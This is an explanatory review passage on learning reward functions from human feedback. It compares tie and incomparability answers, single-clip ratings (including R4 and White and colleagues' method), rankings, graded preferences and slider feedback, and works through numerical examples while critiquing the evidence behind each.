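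On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, agents controlling a four-legged robot learned better from the Equal and Skip oracles than from the basic oracle, even though the basic oracle always picks the better clip. The Equal oracle probably helped because training on a strict choice between two clips pushes their predicted returns apart as if the gap were large, even when it is small. Wrong answers had a more consistent effect than the Equal or Skip options. Performance often suffered when the oracle gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, or chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

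Lee and colleagues also counted ties on Quadruped under different rules for picking pairs, each with a budget of 2,000 queries. Rules that picked the pairs the reward model was least sure about produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns, so a large share of ties doesn't mean the label budget was wasted. Because the labels came from an oracle, these results don't show how people would use a tie button.

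Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that choose which pair of clips to show next. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. A popular selection rule would show speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 because the answer would halve the range, but nobody could see the difference. They proved that two identical clips also satisfy this rule, although the robot can learn nothing from comparing them. Adding an "About Equal" answer removes that flaw.

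They then simulated 100 users with randomly drawn rewards on four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. The "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. The drop in wrong answers was almost guaranteed, because the simulated users followed the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 1. For B and C, that model cuts the chance of picking the worse clip from 45% to 23% just by turning some choices into ties.

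In a second, more informative experiment, Bıyık and colleagues let simulated users answer "About Equal" and compared a program that learned from those answers with one that ignored them. Learning from them helped on three of the four tasks and made very little difference on the fourth, so ties are useful for more than keeping out bad labels. The option also helped when each user had a different threshold for calling clips equal, which the program had to estimate. However, the program's model of ties exactly matched the simulated users, which is the best case for any such method.

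Their human participants could not answer "About Equal". Fifteen people judged clips from the two simulated tasks and twelve judged a real robot arm, and all of them had to pick one option from each pair. When asked, they reported that they couldn't tell some pairs apart, mostly pairs that the popular selection rule had picked. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also used "About Equal" answers in simulation but required people to choose.

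The most direct test of whether to keep ties found little effect. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) used comparisons to train a world model (a program that predicts what state follows an action) instead of a reward model. An oracle preferred whichever of two predictions was closer to the truth and called a tie if their errors were identical. The researchers trained on 10,000 labels, with ties either left out or included as half votes, and ran each version five times on three small puzzles.

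Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave ties out by default but conclude that their method isn't sensitive to the choice. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties lowered the prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 when the program picked situations at random, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 when it concentrated on uncertain ones. On a sliding-tile puzzle, including ties raised the error from 1.26 to 1.27 for random picks and lowered it from 1.32 to 1.27 for uncertain ones. Most of these differences were within the margin of error. The clips lasted a single time step and the ties were exact, so the result is weak evidence about raters who press "tie" for two walks that look much alike.

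### Equally good, or good in different ways

A rater may also fail to choose because each clip is better in a different way. Suppose Walker should be both fast and steady. Clip E scores 5 for speed and 1 for steadiness, and clip F scores 1 for speed and 5 for steadiness. The rater may be unable to pick one but still not think they are equally good. If she did think so, she should prefer a slightly faster version of E to F. If she is instead torn between speed and steadiness, the extra speed may not help her decide.

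In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues argue that a learner should treat indifference and incomparability as separate answers. They accept that some raters can't compare two clips because the question is ambiguous or information is missing. But when objectives conflict, "incomparable" is a rational answer that shows where the conflict lies, and discarding it loses that information. Forcing a choice or recording a tie trains the learner on a single ranking that the rater doesn't actually hold.

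Their model gives every clip one return per objective. With two objectives, let x be the first clip's lead on one and y its lead on the other, where a negative number means it is behind. Each of the four answers gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- First clip better: (x + y) / 2
- Second clip better: −(x + y) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ × |x − y| / √2 + β

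The constants α and β set how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly conflict affects her. For E and F, x is 4 and y is −4. With α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 0.5, the model gives this pair a 57% chance of "incomparable" and a 25% chance of a tie. With the same constants, it gives two identical clips a 7% chance of "incomparable" and a 53% chance of a tie. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model is the same as Davidson's.

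The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large differences has a convex loss, in which every low point is the lowest. Training can therefore get stuck on a poor fit. Even with unlimited labels, the learner can't determine which of two objectives is which or how sharply they conflict, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. It can always recover the sum of the objectives. The proofs assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are and which features of the behaviour matter.

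The method also depends on what raters mean when they press "can't tell". Christiano's instructions were to press it if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. That includes both a clip where the robot has left the screen and one with a hard trade-off between speed and steadiness. Drago and colleagues' model would count both as conflicts between objectives, so an interface built for it needs a separate button for clips that the rater couldn't see or understand.

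## How can ratings of single clips be turned into a reward?

A rater who watches one clip at a time never has to choose between two walks that look alike. If B and C both seem middling, she rates both neutral. But the program then has to convert "neutral" into an amount of reward.

### Treating the rating as a return

The simplest method is regression. The program turns the rating into a number and trains the reward model so that its predicted rewards over the clip add up to that number. For one label,

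loss = (rating − predicted return)²

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used this loss with ratings from 1 to 10. A synthetic oracle assigned the ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten bands of equal width, so each step on the scale stood for the same difference in return.

The steps between a person's ratings may not represent equal differences in return. If the program records bad as 0, neutral as 1 and good as 2, the regression targets for the four Walker clips are 2 for A, 1 for B and C, and 0 for D. The true returns are 4, 2, 1.8 and −1, so the step from bad to neutral is larger than the step from neutral to good. Treating the steps as equal can change what the agent does. Suppose a risky gait produces A's clean strides 55% of the time and D's fall the rest of the time. Its true average return is 1.75, which is worse than the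 2 from B's shuffle. Under the learned reward, it averages 1.1 against B's 1, so the agent chooses the risky gait.

Regression also fixes the zero point of the reward, which comparisons between equally long clips leave undetermined, but it takes that zero from the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, even the worst clip has a positive return. If an episode ends when the agent succeeds, the agent can then collect more reward by delaying success, as in the grid task with 2 added to every reward.

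Christiano and colleagues tried regression with an oracle that gave the exact return of each clip, which is more information than any rating contains. On the simulated robots, fitting those returns still worked much worse than fitting comparisons. They suspect that the size of the returns varied too much for the network to fit them well. Ratings from 1 to 10 limit that variation, so the result is weaker evidence against them than against fitting exact returns.

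### Raters who differ, and raters who change

Two people can agree completely about a clip and still give it different numbers. In the human study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants chose their own scales, so the same number could be near the top of one person's scale and near the bottom of another's. The researchers released the raw ratings with a warning against comparing them directly across people, which is what regression on ratings pooled from several raters does.

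A single rater's standards can also change, as Knox and Stone noted of the people who trained their Tetris agent. Kharyal and colleagues connect this to response shift, a term from health research for changes in people's internal standards over time. If the rater calls B neutral at the start and bad an hour later, regression predicts 0.5 for it. The problem is worse if her standards rise exactly as fast as the agent improves. She then keeps answering "neutral" while the returns climb from 2 to 4, and the reward model learns to reward the earlier and later behavior equally. Tiredness and wandering attention add to the problem.

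Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, tried to keep scores consistent through interface design. The rater scores a whole episode from 0 to 10 while seeing four episodes she scored earlier. Two are chosen because their predicted returns are closest to the new episode's, and two because the robot's movements are most similar. The rater can correct old scores or skip an episode she finds hard to score. In a small test with people on a button-pressing task, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. The test didn't include a version without the reference episodes, so how much they help is unknown.

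Liu and colleagues also avoided regression by turning scores into comparisons, with the higher score winning, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them. Only the order of the scores decides the winner, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equal. Each episode can be paired with every other one, so 300 scores give up to 44,850 pairs, though these contain much less information than 44,850 separate judgements.

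The gap between the scores does affect how firmly the program trusts the pair. If the scores differ by d points, the training target for the winner is

1 − 1 / (2 × (d + 2)²)

A gap of one point gives a target of 0.944, and a gap of ten points gives 0.997. With Liu and colleagues' settings, the winner's target never drops below 0.875, although they describe it as approaching one half for similar scores. The program therefore still treats small gaps as fairly reliable. When they added moderate random errors to an oracle's scores, this rule beat both treating the scores as error-free and making a fixed allowance for errors on the two tasks tested. With larger errors, it kept a clear advantage on only one of them.

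### Classes with movable boundaries

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats a rating as a class, such as "bad" or "good", rather than an amount of reward. The program has to predict which class the rater will choose.

It starts by putting the predicted returns of all rated clips on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised return = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

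If the model predicts the true returns for the Walker clips, A gets 1, B gets 0.6, C gets 0.56 and D gets 0.

Next the program places boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it. She called one clip bad, two neutral and one good. The program sorts the clips by normalised return and puts the first boundary halfway between the lowest two, at (0 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.28. It puts the second halfway between the highest two, at (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. "Bad" runs from 0 to 0.28, "neutral" from 0.28 to 0.8 and "good" from 0.8 to 1. This method adapts to how generous the rater is. If a strict rater calls only a tenth of the clips good, the "good" class contains only the tenth of clips with the highest predicted returns.

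Each clip then gets a score for each class. With r for the normalised return,

score = −k × (r − lower boundary) × (r − upper boundary)

Each class's score is positive inside the class, zero on its boundaries and negative outside. The probability of a class is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constant k is a noise parameter, and a larger value means assuming a more reliable rater. With k = 30, the scores for B are −5.76 for bad, 1.92 for neutral and −2.4 for good, so the probability of "neutral" is 0.986.

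The loss is again the cross-entropy loss, now applied to the class that the rater chose:

| Clip | Normalised return | Bad | Neutral | Good | Rater's answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 98.7% | Good | 0.013 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0% | 98.6% | 1.3% | Neutral | 0.014 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 0.6% | Neutral | 0.007 |
| D | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Bad | 0.001 |

The boundaries depend on how many clips are in each class, not on which clips they are. Suppose the model put B and D in the wrong order, with B at 0 and D at 0.6. The boundaries would stay the same, but B's loss would rise to 6.7 and D's to 7.7, and training would push B up and D down.

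This loss takes the order of the classes into account, because all the class probabilities come from a single return. If the model places D among the neutral clips at 0.6, the loss is 7.7. If it places D at the very top, the loss is 21.6. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that a loss of this type ignores the order and penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1, which is true of many classifiers but not of this one.

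To fix this, they added a regression loss and let the program learn how much weight to give each loss. On six simulated tasks, with 2,000 ratings from an oracle and two to six classes, the combination usually did better than either loss alone. Regression alone sometimes did well too, but less reliably as the number of classes changed, and it benefited from the oracle's ratings never drifting.

The best value of k is uncertain. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tested values from 0.1 to 10 with simulated ratings on three robots, using two and six classes. A value of 1 gave the highest average in four of the six cases, although many of the differences were small compared with the spread between runs. With k = 1, the model treats each rating as weak evidence, giving B only a 38% chance of being neutral, with 33% for good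 and 29% for bad.

### A good fit can be the wrong reward

The loss of White and colleagues depends on where a clip's return falls within its class, as well as on whether the class is right. For neutral clips in the example, the loss is lowest at a return of about 0.53, close to the middle of the class. White and colleagues describe the loss as lowest in the middle of every class, but by their formula the loss for a good clip keeps falling until its return reaches 1, and the loss for a bad clip keeps falling until its return reaches 0.

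As a result, training pushes the returns of clips in the same class closer together. With the true returns, the total loss of the four clips is 0.035. A false reward could give B and C a return of 1.5 each and leave A and D unchanged. B and C would then both move to 0.5, the boundaries would move to 0.25 and 0.75, and the total loss would fall to 0.022. Training therefore favors the false reward, even though the rater made no mistakes and the true reward puts every clip in its proper class.

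Kharyal and colleagues used a similar example to prove the general point that the true reward may not have the lowest loss if the true returns lie away from the favourite places. White and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, that their method doesn't try to tell apart clips with the same rating. In fact, it treats differences between them as errors.

An extreme clip can also distort the learned reward. If D were a disaster with a return of −96, the normalised returns of A, B and C would be 1, 0.98 and 0.978. The boundary between neutral and good would be at 0.99, and the model's predicted probability that B is neutral would drop from 99% to 54%. Training could reduce the loss by moving B and C towards the middle of the scale, which would make D look less bad than it was.

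### When nearly every clip is bad

An untrained Walker mostly falls over, so raters may score hardly any of the first few hundred clips above "bad". White and colleagues name this imbalance as a limitation of their method. It affects comparisons less, because every pair has a winner unless the rater calls a tie.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* how imbalance can make the boundaries between ratings unreliable. Training uses small batches of labels and recalculates the normalised returns and boundaries for each batch. If one clip in a hundred is good, about half of all batches of 64 contain no good clip. In a batch of only bad clips, the best one still gets a normalised return of 1, and "bad" covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The boundaries therefore mean different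 things in different batches. In their experiments, the reward model tended to put every clip in the most common class.

They made sure that every batch contained clips from all classes, and gave rare classes more weight in the loss. They also replaced the logarithm with the absolute error, which for a single label equals 2 × (1 − the probability of the rater's answer). This never exceeds 2, which limits the effect of one wrong rating, whereas the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, all the changes helped, the absolute error most. The ratings in these tests came from a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, rather than from people, and its mistakes may differ from human ones.

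### Learning only from the order of the classes

Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning (R4), a method by Kharyal and colleagues, does not use class boundaries. It assumes only that a clip in a higher class has a higher return than a clip in a lower one.

The program draws one clip at random from each class, say D from bad, B from neutral and A from good. It predicts their returns, ranks them from 0 upwards, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

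loss = average of (rank − rating)²

Suppose the model first predicts returns of 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for D. The ranks are 1, 2 and 0, while the ratings are 2, 1 and 0, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. The program can't learn from this loss directly, because ranks change only in whole steps. Raising A's predicted return from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves all the ranks unchanged, so the slope of the loss is zero.

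R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. With Kharyal and colleagues' setting, the soft ranks are 1.0 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.6 for D, and the loss is 0.51. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises A's return to 1.17 and lowers B's to 0.63 and D's to −0.3. The order is now right and the loss is 0.06. Once neighbouring returns are at least 1 apart, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones and the loss is zero. In practice the program makes 64 such draws for each update, so a single odd draw has little influence.

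With the true returns of the Walker clips, the loss is zero whether the program draws B or C as the neutral clip. B and C never appear in the same draw, so the loss does not push their returns closer together. Every draw includes a clip from each class, however few clips the class has. This handles class imbalance, but it gives rare labels great weight. If a rater puts only one clip in her top class, that clip appears in every draw, even if she chose that label by pressing the wrong key.

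### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues proved that the lowest loss in R4 picks out exactly the rewards that agree with the ratings. A reward agrees if it gives every clip in a higher class a higher return than every clip in a lower class. They call the set of solutions complete because it leaves out no reward that agrees, and minimal because it lets in none that disagrees. The proof needs three assumptions:

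- The rater judges by a fixed reward and sorts the clips without any error, so that each class covers its own range of returns.
- The reward model is able to represent her reward.
- The soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks.

If a reward puts the classes in the right order, the ranks equal the ratings in every draw, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero in every possible draw, the ranks always equal the ratings, so every clip must have a higher return than any clip from a lower class. With four classes, this converse still holds for a slightly higher loss if no soft rank is off by more than about 0.41.

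The true reward is therefore always among the solutions, which the older loss does not guarantee. But many false rewards are also solutions. For example, returns of 4 for A, 2 for B, 3.9 for C and −1 for D satisfy the theorem, although they make C almost as good as A. More classes would rule out some of these false rewards. The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour that no one has rated, which the agent is likely to produce a lot of.

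The hardest assumption to accept is that ratings contain no errors. It fails when a rater calls B neutral in the morning and bad in the afternoon, or when raters use different scales. Kharyal and colleagues also analysed noisy ratings and found that the loss moves each clip's rank towards its average rating, so random errors should do no lasting harm as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. The analysis leaves out how noise affects which clips the program draws together. It also doesn't show that the method can withstand a steady bias, such as standards that rise throughout the session.

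In simulation, R4 was robust to small rating errors. On a task of balancing two linked poles, the researchers moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of its ratings moved did about as well as the older loss with 10% moved.

They also compared the two losses on fixed sets of clips, with error-free simulated ratings and the same number of clips in each class. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, R4 agents ended with an average return of 3,638, while agents trained with the other loss averaged 1,746. On the pole tasks, the final returns were similar but R4 agents learned faster. When the program collected ratings during training, R4 did far better on some tasks, such as Walker, where it reached 737 against 77. It did no better on others, such as two tasks with a four-legged robot, where the methods finished about level.

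### How many classes?

More classes record finer differences, but the rater has to remember what each one means. White and colleagues tested this on Cheetah, a task where the robot should run as fast as possible. One expert, also one of the researchers, rated clips using two to eight classes, and they trained three agents for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers think two classes give too little information, while eight are hard to define and apply consistently.

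The explanation is plausible, but one rater and three runs are weak evidence for it. Another possible explanation is that the loss itself can work poorly with many classes. In White and colleagues' simulated tests, more classes improved results on Walker but worsened them on the four-legged Quadruped. Forgetting what the classes mean can't explain the Quadruped result, because the ratings came from an oracle. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the evenly spaced thresholds they gave the oracle. Rose and colleagues attribute such problems to class imbalance, since clips from an untrained robot leave some classes nearly empty. They also found that results on Cheetah depended on how strict the oracle was.

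When Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of classes on Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm should move its tip to a target, R4's performance hardly changed, while that of the older loss varied a great deal. The labels again came from an oracle, so the experiment doesn't show how many classes a person can use well.

Luu and colleagues got the best results with two rating classes when a robot arm had to sweep a puck into a hole, and with three when it had to open a drawer. Four classes did worse on both tasks. The researchers point out that a puck is either in the hole or not, but a drawer can be half open. Their rater was a vision-language model, but using as many classes as the task has recognisable stages seems sensible for human raters too.

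R4 can add or merge rating classes during training because it uses only their order. In the simulated Walker experiments, the oracle used 16 classes for the first 40 labels, with fine distinctions among bad clips, and the program later merged some of these to leave ten. A person could similarly add a class when she sees a clip better or worse than any before it.

### Eight people rate two robots

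Kharyal and colleagues let the eight participants in their study do this. Most participants worked or studied in computing. Seven rated clips of Reacher, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling.

The instructions explained the goal and described good and bad behaviour. For Hopper, the order from worst to best was: falling at once, standing briefly before falling, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row. Participants practised for as long as they liked and chose their own number of classes. They could extend the scale during the task, for example by giving a −1 if a clip was worse than anything they had rated 0. They could also replay clips, or skip one if they felt unsure.

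Participants saw 159 clips of Reacher or 115 of Hopper. For each person and task, the program trained on 100 randomly chosen ratings. It trained five reward models for each person and one agent for each reward model. The study never mixed ratings from different people, so it avoided the problem of differing scales but could not test a solution to it.

People used a little over six classes on average in both tasks, and some used as many as 12. The classes were very unbalanced, and some contained a single clip. This was a harder test than the balanced simulated data, but R4 still did clearly better than White and colleagues' loss. On Reacher, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, R4 agents averaged −27.7 and the others averaged −44.6. On Hopper, the averages were 1,410 and 724. Both differences were statistically significant.

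The Reacher result is less impressive when compared with the clips that people had rated. Those clips were whole episodes with an average return of −13.3, and the worst had −45. So the R4 agents did worse than the average clip in their own training data, and the other agents did about as badly as the worst one. Learning may have been easier on Hopper because clips lasted up to 200 time steps but ended early if the robot fell, so bad clips tended to be short. A reward model that gave the same positive reward at every time step would already have put many clips in the right order.

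Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The average overall workload was 2.05. Mental demand and effort were both 2.29, and feeling insecure was 1.29. These scores come from only five people, because the researchers added the questionnaire after the first three participants had finished.

Kharyal and colleagues conclude that rating clips is not very demanding, which is fair for sessions of about an hour. But nobody in the study judged pairs of the same clips, so a workload of 2.05 is not evidence that rating is easier than comparing. White and colleagues studied that question by having 20 people try both.

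## What do rankings and graded preferences add to a simple choice?

A rater who ranks several clips, or marks how much better one clip is than another, still judges clips side by side, so she doesn't need the fixed standard of "good" that a rating requires. But each answer can give the program more information than a choice between two clips.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The usual model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices from the top down. The rater picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step,

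P(picking clip i) = exp(R(i)) / (sum of exp(R) over all clips still left)

With only two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For the four Walker clips, whose returns are 4, 2, 1.8 and −1, the order A, B, C, D needs three choices:

| Step | Clips left | Pick | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.80 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.54 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.94 |

Multiplying the chances gives a probability of about 0.40 for the whole ranking. The order A, C, B, D, which swaps the two shuffling clips, has a probability of 0.33, and the exact reverse of the right order has a probability of about 6 in 100,000. To fit the reward model, the program again minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.91 for the right order.

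A ranking also gives some information about the sizes of the gaps between items. The order A, B, C, D implies that the gap between A and D is larger than the gap between A and B, but it doesn't show whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

### Why six pairs are not six labels

The program can also split the ranking into its six pairs and fit each one with the Bradley-Terry model. With the true returns, the six probabilities multiply to 0.39, so the two losses are almost the same here. But six separate comparisons can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds no information. A ranking of four clips therefore carries at most 4.6 bits, against 6 for six separate comparisons.

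When a ranking is split into pairs, one mistake can also affect several pairs. Suppose the rater accidentally drags D to the top and leaves the other three in order. With a step size of 1, the Plackett-Luce loss raises D's return by 0.99, because it treats the ranking as one bad choice followed by two reasonable ones. Adding up the losses of the six pairs raises D's return by 2.89, as if the rater had made three separate mistakes. However, the Plackett-Luce loss doesn't always limit the effect of a mistake this way. If she drops A to the bottom, the ranking is treated as if she had passed over A three times, and A's return falls by 2.69, almost as much as the 2.77 with split pairs.

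*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting a reward model to full rankings with splitting each ranking into pairs first. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Under these assumptions, both methods eventually find the correct weights, but with enough data the full ranking likelihood gives estimates with less random error.

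The theory doesn't settle which method is more accurate with small amounts of data. The error limit that Zhu and colleagues proved for the full likelihood grows with the square of the number of items ranked, while their limit for split pairs has no such factor. They suspect this difference comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness of the full likelihood. In their simulations, with 10 to 500 rankings and rewards built from three features, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

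### Building a ranking two clips at a time

A rater doesn't have to see all the clips at once to produce a ranking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a method called SeqRank that asks only for ordinary comparisons but links them together. In the usual method, every comparison uses two fresh clips, so 100 answers need 200 clips. In SeqRank, each question pairs one new clip with one that the rater has already seen, so 100 answers need 101. Two schemes differ in which old clip comes back:

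- In sequential comparison, the rater compares the new clip with the one shown just before it.
- In root comparison, she compares the new clip with the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues asked their expert the same question in 2012.

The program then adds pairs by assuming that preferences are transitive: if a rater prefers A to B and B to D, she also prefers A to D. Suppose the Walker clips arrive in the order B, D, A, C. Under root comparison, the rater prefers B to D, then A to B, then A to C, so the program adds the pair in which A is preferred to D. Under sequential comparison, she compares B with D, D with A, and A with C, and prefers B, A and A. No clip is preferred in one comparison and rejected in another, so the program adds nothing. Hwang and colleagues calculated that, over many random orders, sequential comparison yields about 1.39 pairs per answer and root comparison approaches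 2.

The extra pairs are no more independent than those from a ranking. If the rater wrongly prefers D to the best clip so far, the program also records D as better than every clip below that one. Another drawback of root comparison is that most answers only place the new clip somewhere below the best so far. In a run of 100 clips in random order, the best clip changes only about four times.

Despite these drawbacks, root comparison did well in simulation. Hwang and colleagues trained agents on five locomotion tasks and six tasks with a robot arm, ten times each. An oracle that never made a mistake answered every question:

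| | Separate pairs | Sequential comparison | Root comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average locomotion reward | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Average success with the robot arm | 66% | 67% | 82% |

The reported gains for root comparison, 29.0% in locomotion and 25.0% in manipulation, come from these averages. The manipulation figure is relative, since success rose by 16 percentage points. More than 60% of the locomotion gain comes from the four-legged robot Quadruped, whose reward rose from 354 to 729. On Walker, the reward rose only from 863 to 908.

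The oracle also made the test easy for the method. Its answers are always transitive, so every pair the program added was correct. The oracle supplied up to 40,000 labels per run, far more than a person could.

Hwang and colleagues then tested the schemes on 35 people, using the running robot Cheetah. Five participants trained agents from scratch with 200 labels. Root comparison produced 48% more reward than separate pairs, and sequential comparison produced 39% more. The others gave 20 labels each to improve agents that had already trained on simulated feedback, and both schemes again beat separate pairs. Participants also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less stress. Separate pairs averaged 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and root comparison 3.93, and the differences were statistically significant. People said it was convenient to compare each clip with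 their favourite so far. Five people are too few to estimate the gain in reward precisely, but the satisfaction scores come from human raters rather than an oracle.

SeqRank leaves many clips unordered, whereas *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete list. The rater compares each new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until she has placed it. If she calls two clips equal, they share a place. Ranking 100 clips this way takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 pairs. Using 573 separate comparisons would have covered 1,146 different clips, so the list provides more relations between clips but less variety of behaviour. Choi and colleagues limit this loss by building several short lists.

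The method also assumes that ties are transitive, which fails if raters call a tie whenever the difference seems small. A rater who calls a tie when returns differ by less than 1 would judge clips with returns of 1 and 1.8 equal, and also clips with returns of 1.8 and 2.6, but she would prefer the clip with a return of 2.6 to the one with a return of 1.

Choi and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on most tasks, but they also changed the formula that links returns to choices, so the lists may not account for all of the improvement. In most of their tests, splitting the list into pairs worked better than the Plackett-Luce loss. This doesn't contradict the theory from Zhu and colleagues, which assumes a rater who picks the best clip from the whole set, then the next best, whereas these lists come from a series of comparisons. The full likelihood is only guaranteed to have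 an advantage when the model matches the way people produce the ranking.

### How much better?

A rater can also directly indicate how strong a preference is by marking one clip as slightly or much better than the other. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to use such answers.

With soft labels, the program turns the rater's answer into a target probability. If "A is slightly better than B" means 0.7, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a difference in return of 0.85. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip is a soft label of 0.5. Soft labels let the program learn the size of a difference even from a rater who never makes mistakes.

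With margins, the program subtracts a fixed amount from the difference in return before calculating the probability. Suppose "much better" has a margin of 2, and the model already predicts that A leads B by 2. Subtracting the margin makes the predicted chance 50%, so marking A as much better moves each return by 0.5, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary choice.

In both methods, the designer has to decide what "slightly" and "much" are worth, which is the same difficulty that regression has with ratings.

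In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) let the label take any value from 0 to 1. They report higher rewards than with plain choices on four of five simulated robots, and about the same reward on the fifth, Hopper. But their rule for simulated labels sets the grade from the return of the better clip alone. If returns run from −1 to 4, the rule grades both B over C and B over D at 0.8, although the second gap is 15 times as large. The labels in effect combine a choice with a rating of the winner, so the results are poor evidence about grading the difference.

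Another option is to estimate the strength of a preference from the rater's behaviour. *ResponseRank* (2025) can use response time, treating a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference. It ranks comparisons, not clips, from the strongest preference to the weakest, and fits that order with the Plackett-Luce model. This adds no work for the rater, but a slow answer may mean that she was distracted rather than that her preference was weak.

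### A slider between two clips

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the grades with a slider. One end, 1, means a strong preference for the first clip, the other end, −1, means a strong preference for the second, and 0 means no preference. A user who makes no errors puts the slider at

slider = (R(first) − R(second)) / (α × δ)

and stops at the end of the bar if the result is beyond 1 or −1. Here δ is the largest difference in return between any two clips. The constant α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the user goes to an extreme: with α = 0.5, half the largest difference is enough. If the four Walker clips were the only ones, δ would be 5:

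| Clips | Difference in return | Slider, α = 1 | Slider, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B and D | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A and D | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If a user sets the slider to exactly 0.4 for A over B and 0.04 for B over C, the program learns that A's lead over B is ten times B's lead over C. Wilde and colleagues proved that if users make no errors, the largest possible mistake about the reward is never larger with slider answers than with choices on the same questions.

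For real users, they added normally distributed noise to the slider's position and rounded it to the nearest step on the bar. With a step of 1, the slider has only three positions and becomes a choice between two options with an "About Equal" button. The program keeps track of which rewards and values of α remain plausible, so it can allow for users who push the slider further than others. Its reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a neural network.

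Wilde and colleagues simulated 284 users with different preferences and values of α, each answering 20 questions about a driving task, and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones (1 is a perfect match). When the program chose informative questions, the slider scored 0.86 and the three-way choice 0.77. With random questions, they scored 0.75 and 0.64. The gain in driving reward was smaller, because with informative questions the three-way choice already reached 97% of the best possible reward, and the slider reached 100%. The simulated users followed the same model as the program, which favors the slider.

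### What people made of the slider

Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies with video clips of a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) serving a drink. Participants decided for themselves which of three drinks the robot should bring, which way a pan should point, whether the drink should pass over the pan or behind it, how high the arm should go and how fast it should move. They wrote down these preferences before starting, to help them stay consistent.

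Eighteen people took part in the first study. They answered ten random questions with the three-way choice, ten random questions with the slider, and ten informative questions with the slider. The 14 people in the second study used both formats on informative questions. After each set of ten, participants watched the clip that the program predicted they would like best and rated how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten further slider questions, which the researchers held back to test the learned reward. The studies tested six hypotheses:

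| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The program learns faster from the slider than from choices | Supported in both studies |
| It learns faster from informative questions than from random ones | Supported |
| People prefer the robot's final behaviour after informative questions | Weakly supported |
| People prefer the robot's final behaviour after using the slider | No significant difference |
| People find the slider as easy as the choice | Rejected: the choice was slightly easier |
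| People find the slider as expressive as the choice | No significant difference |

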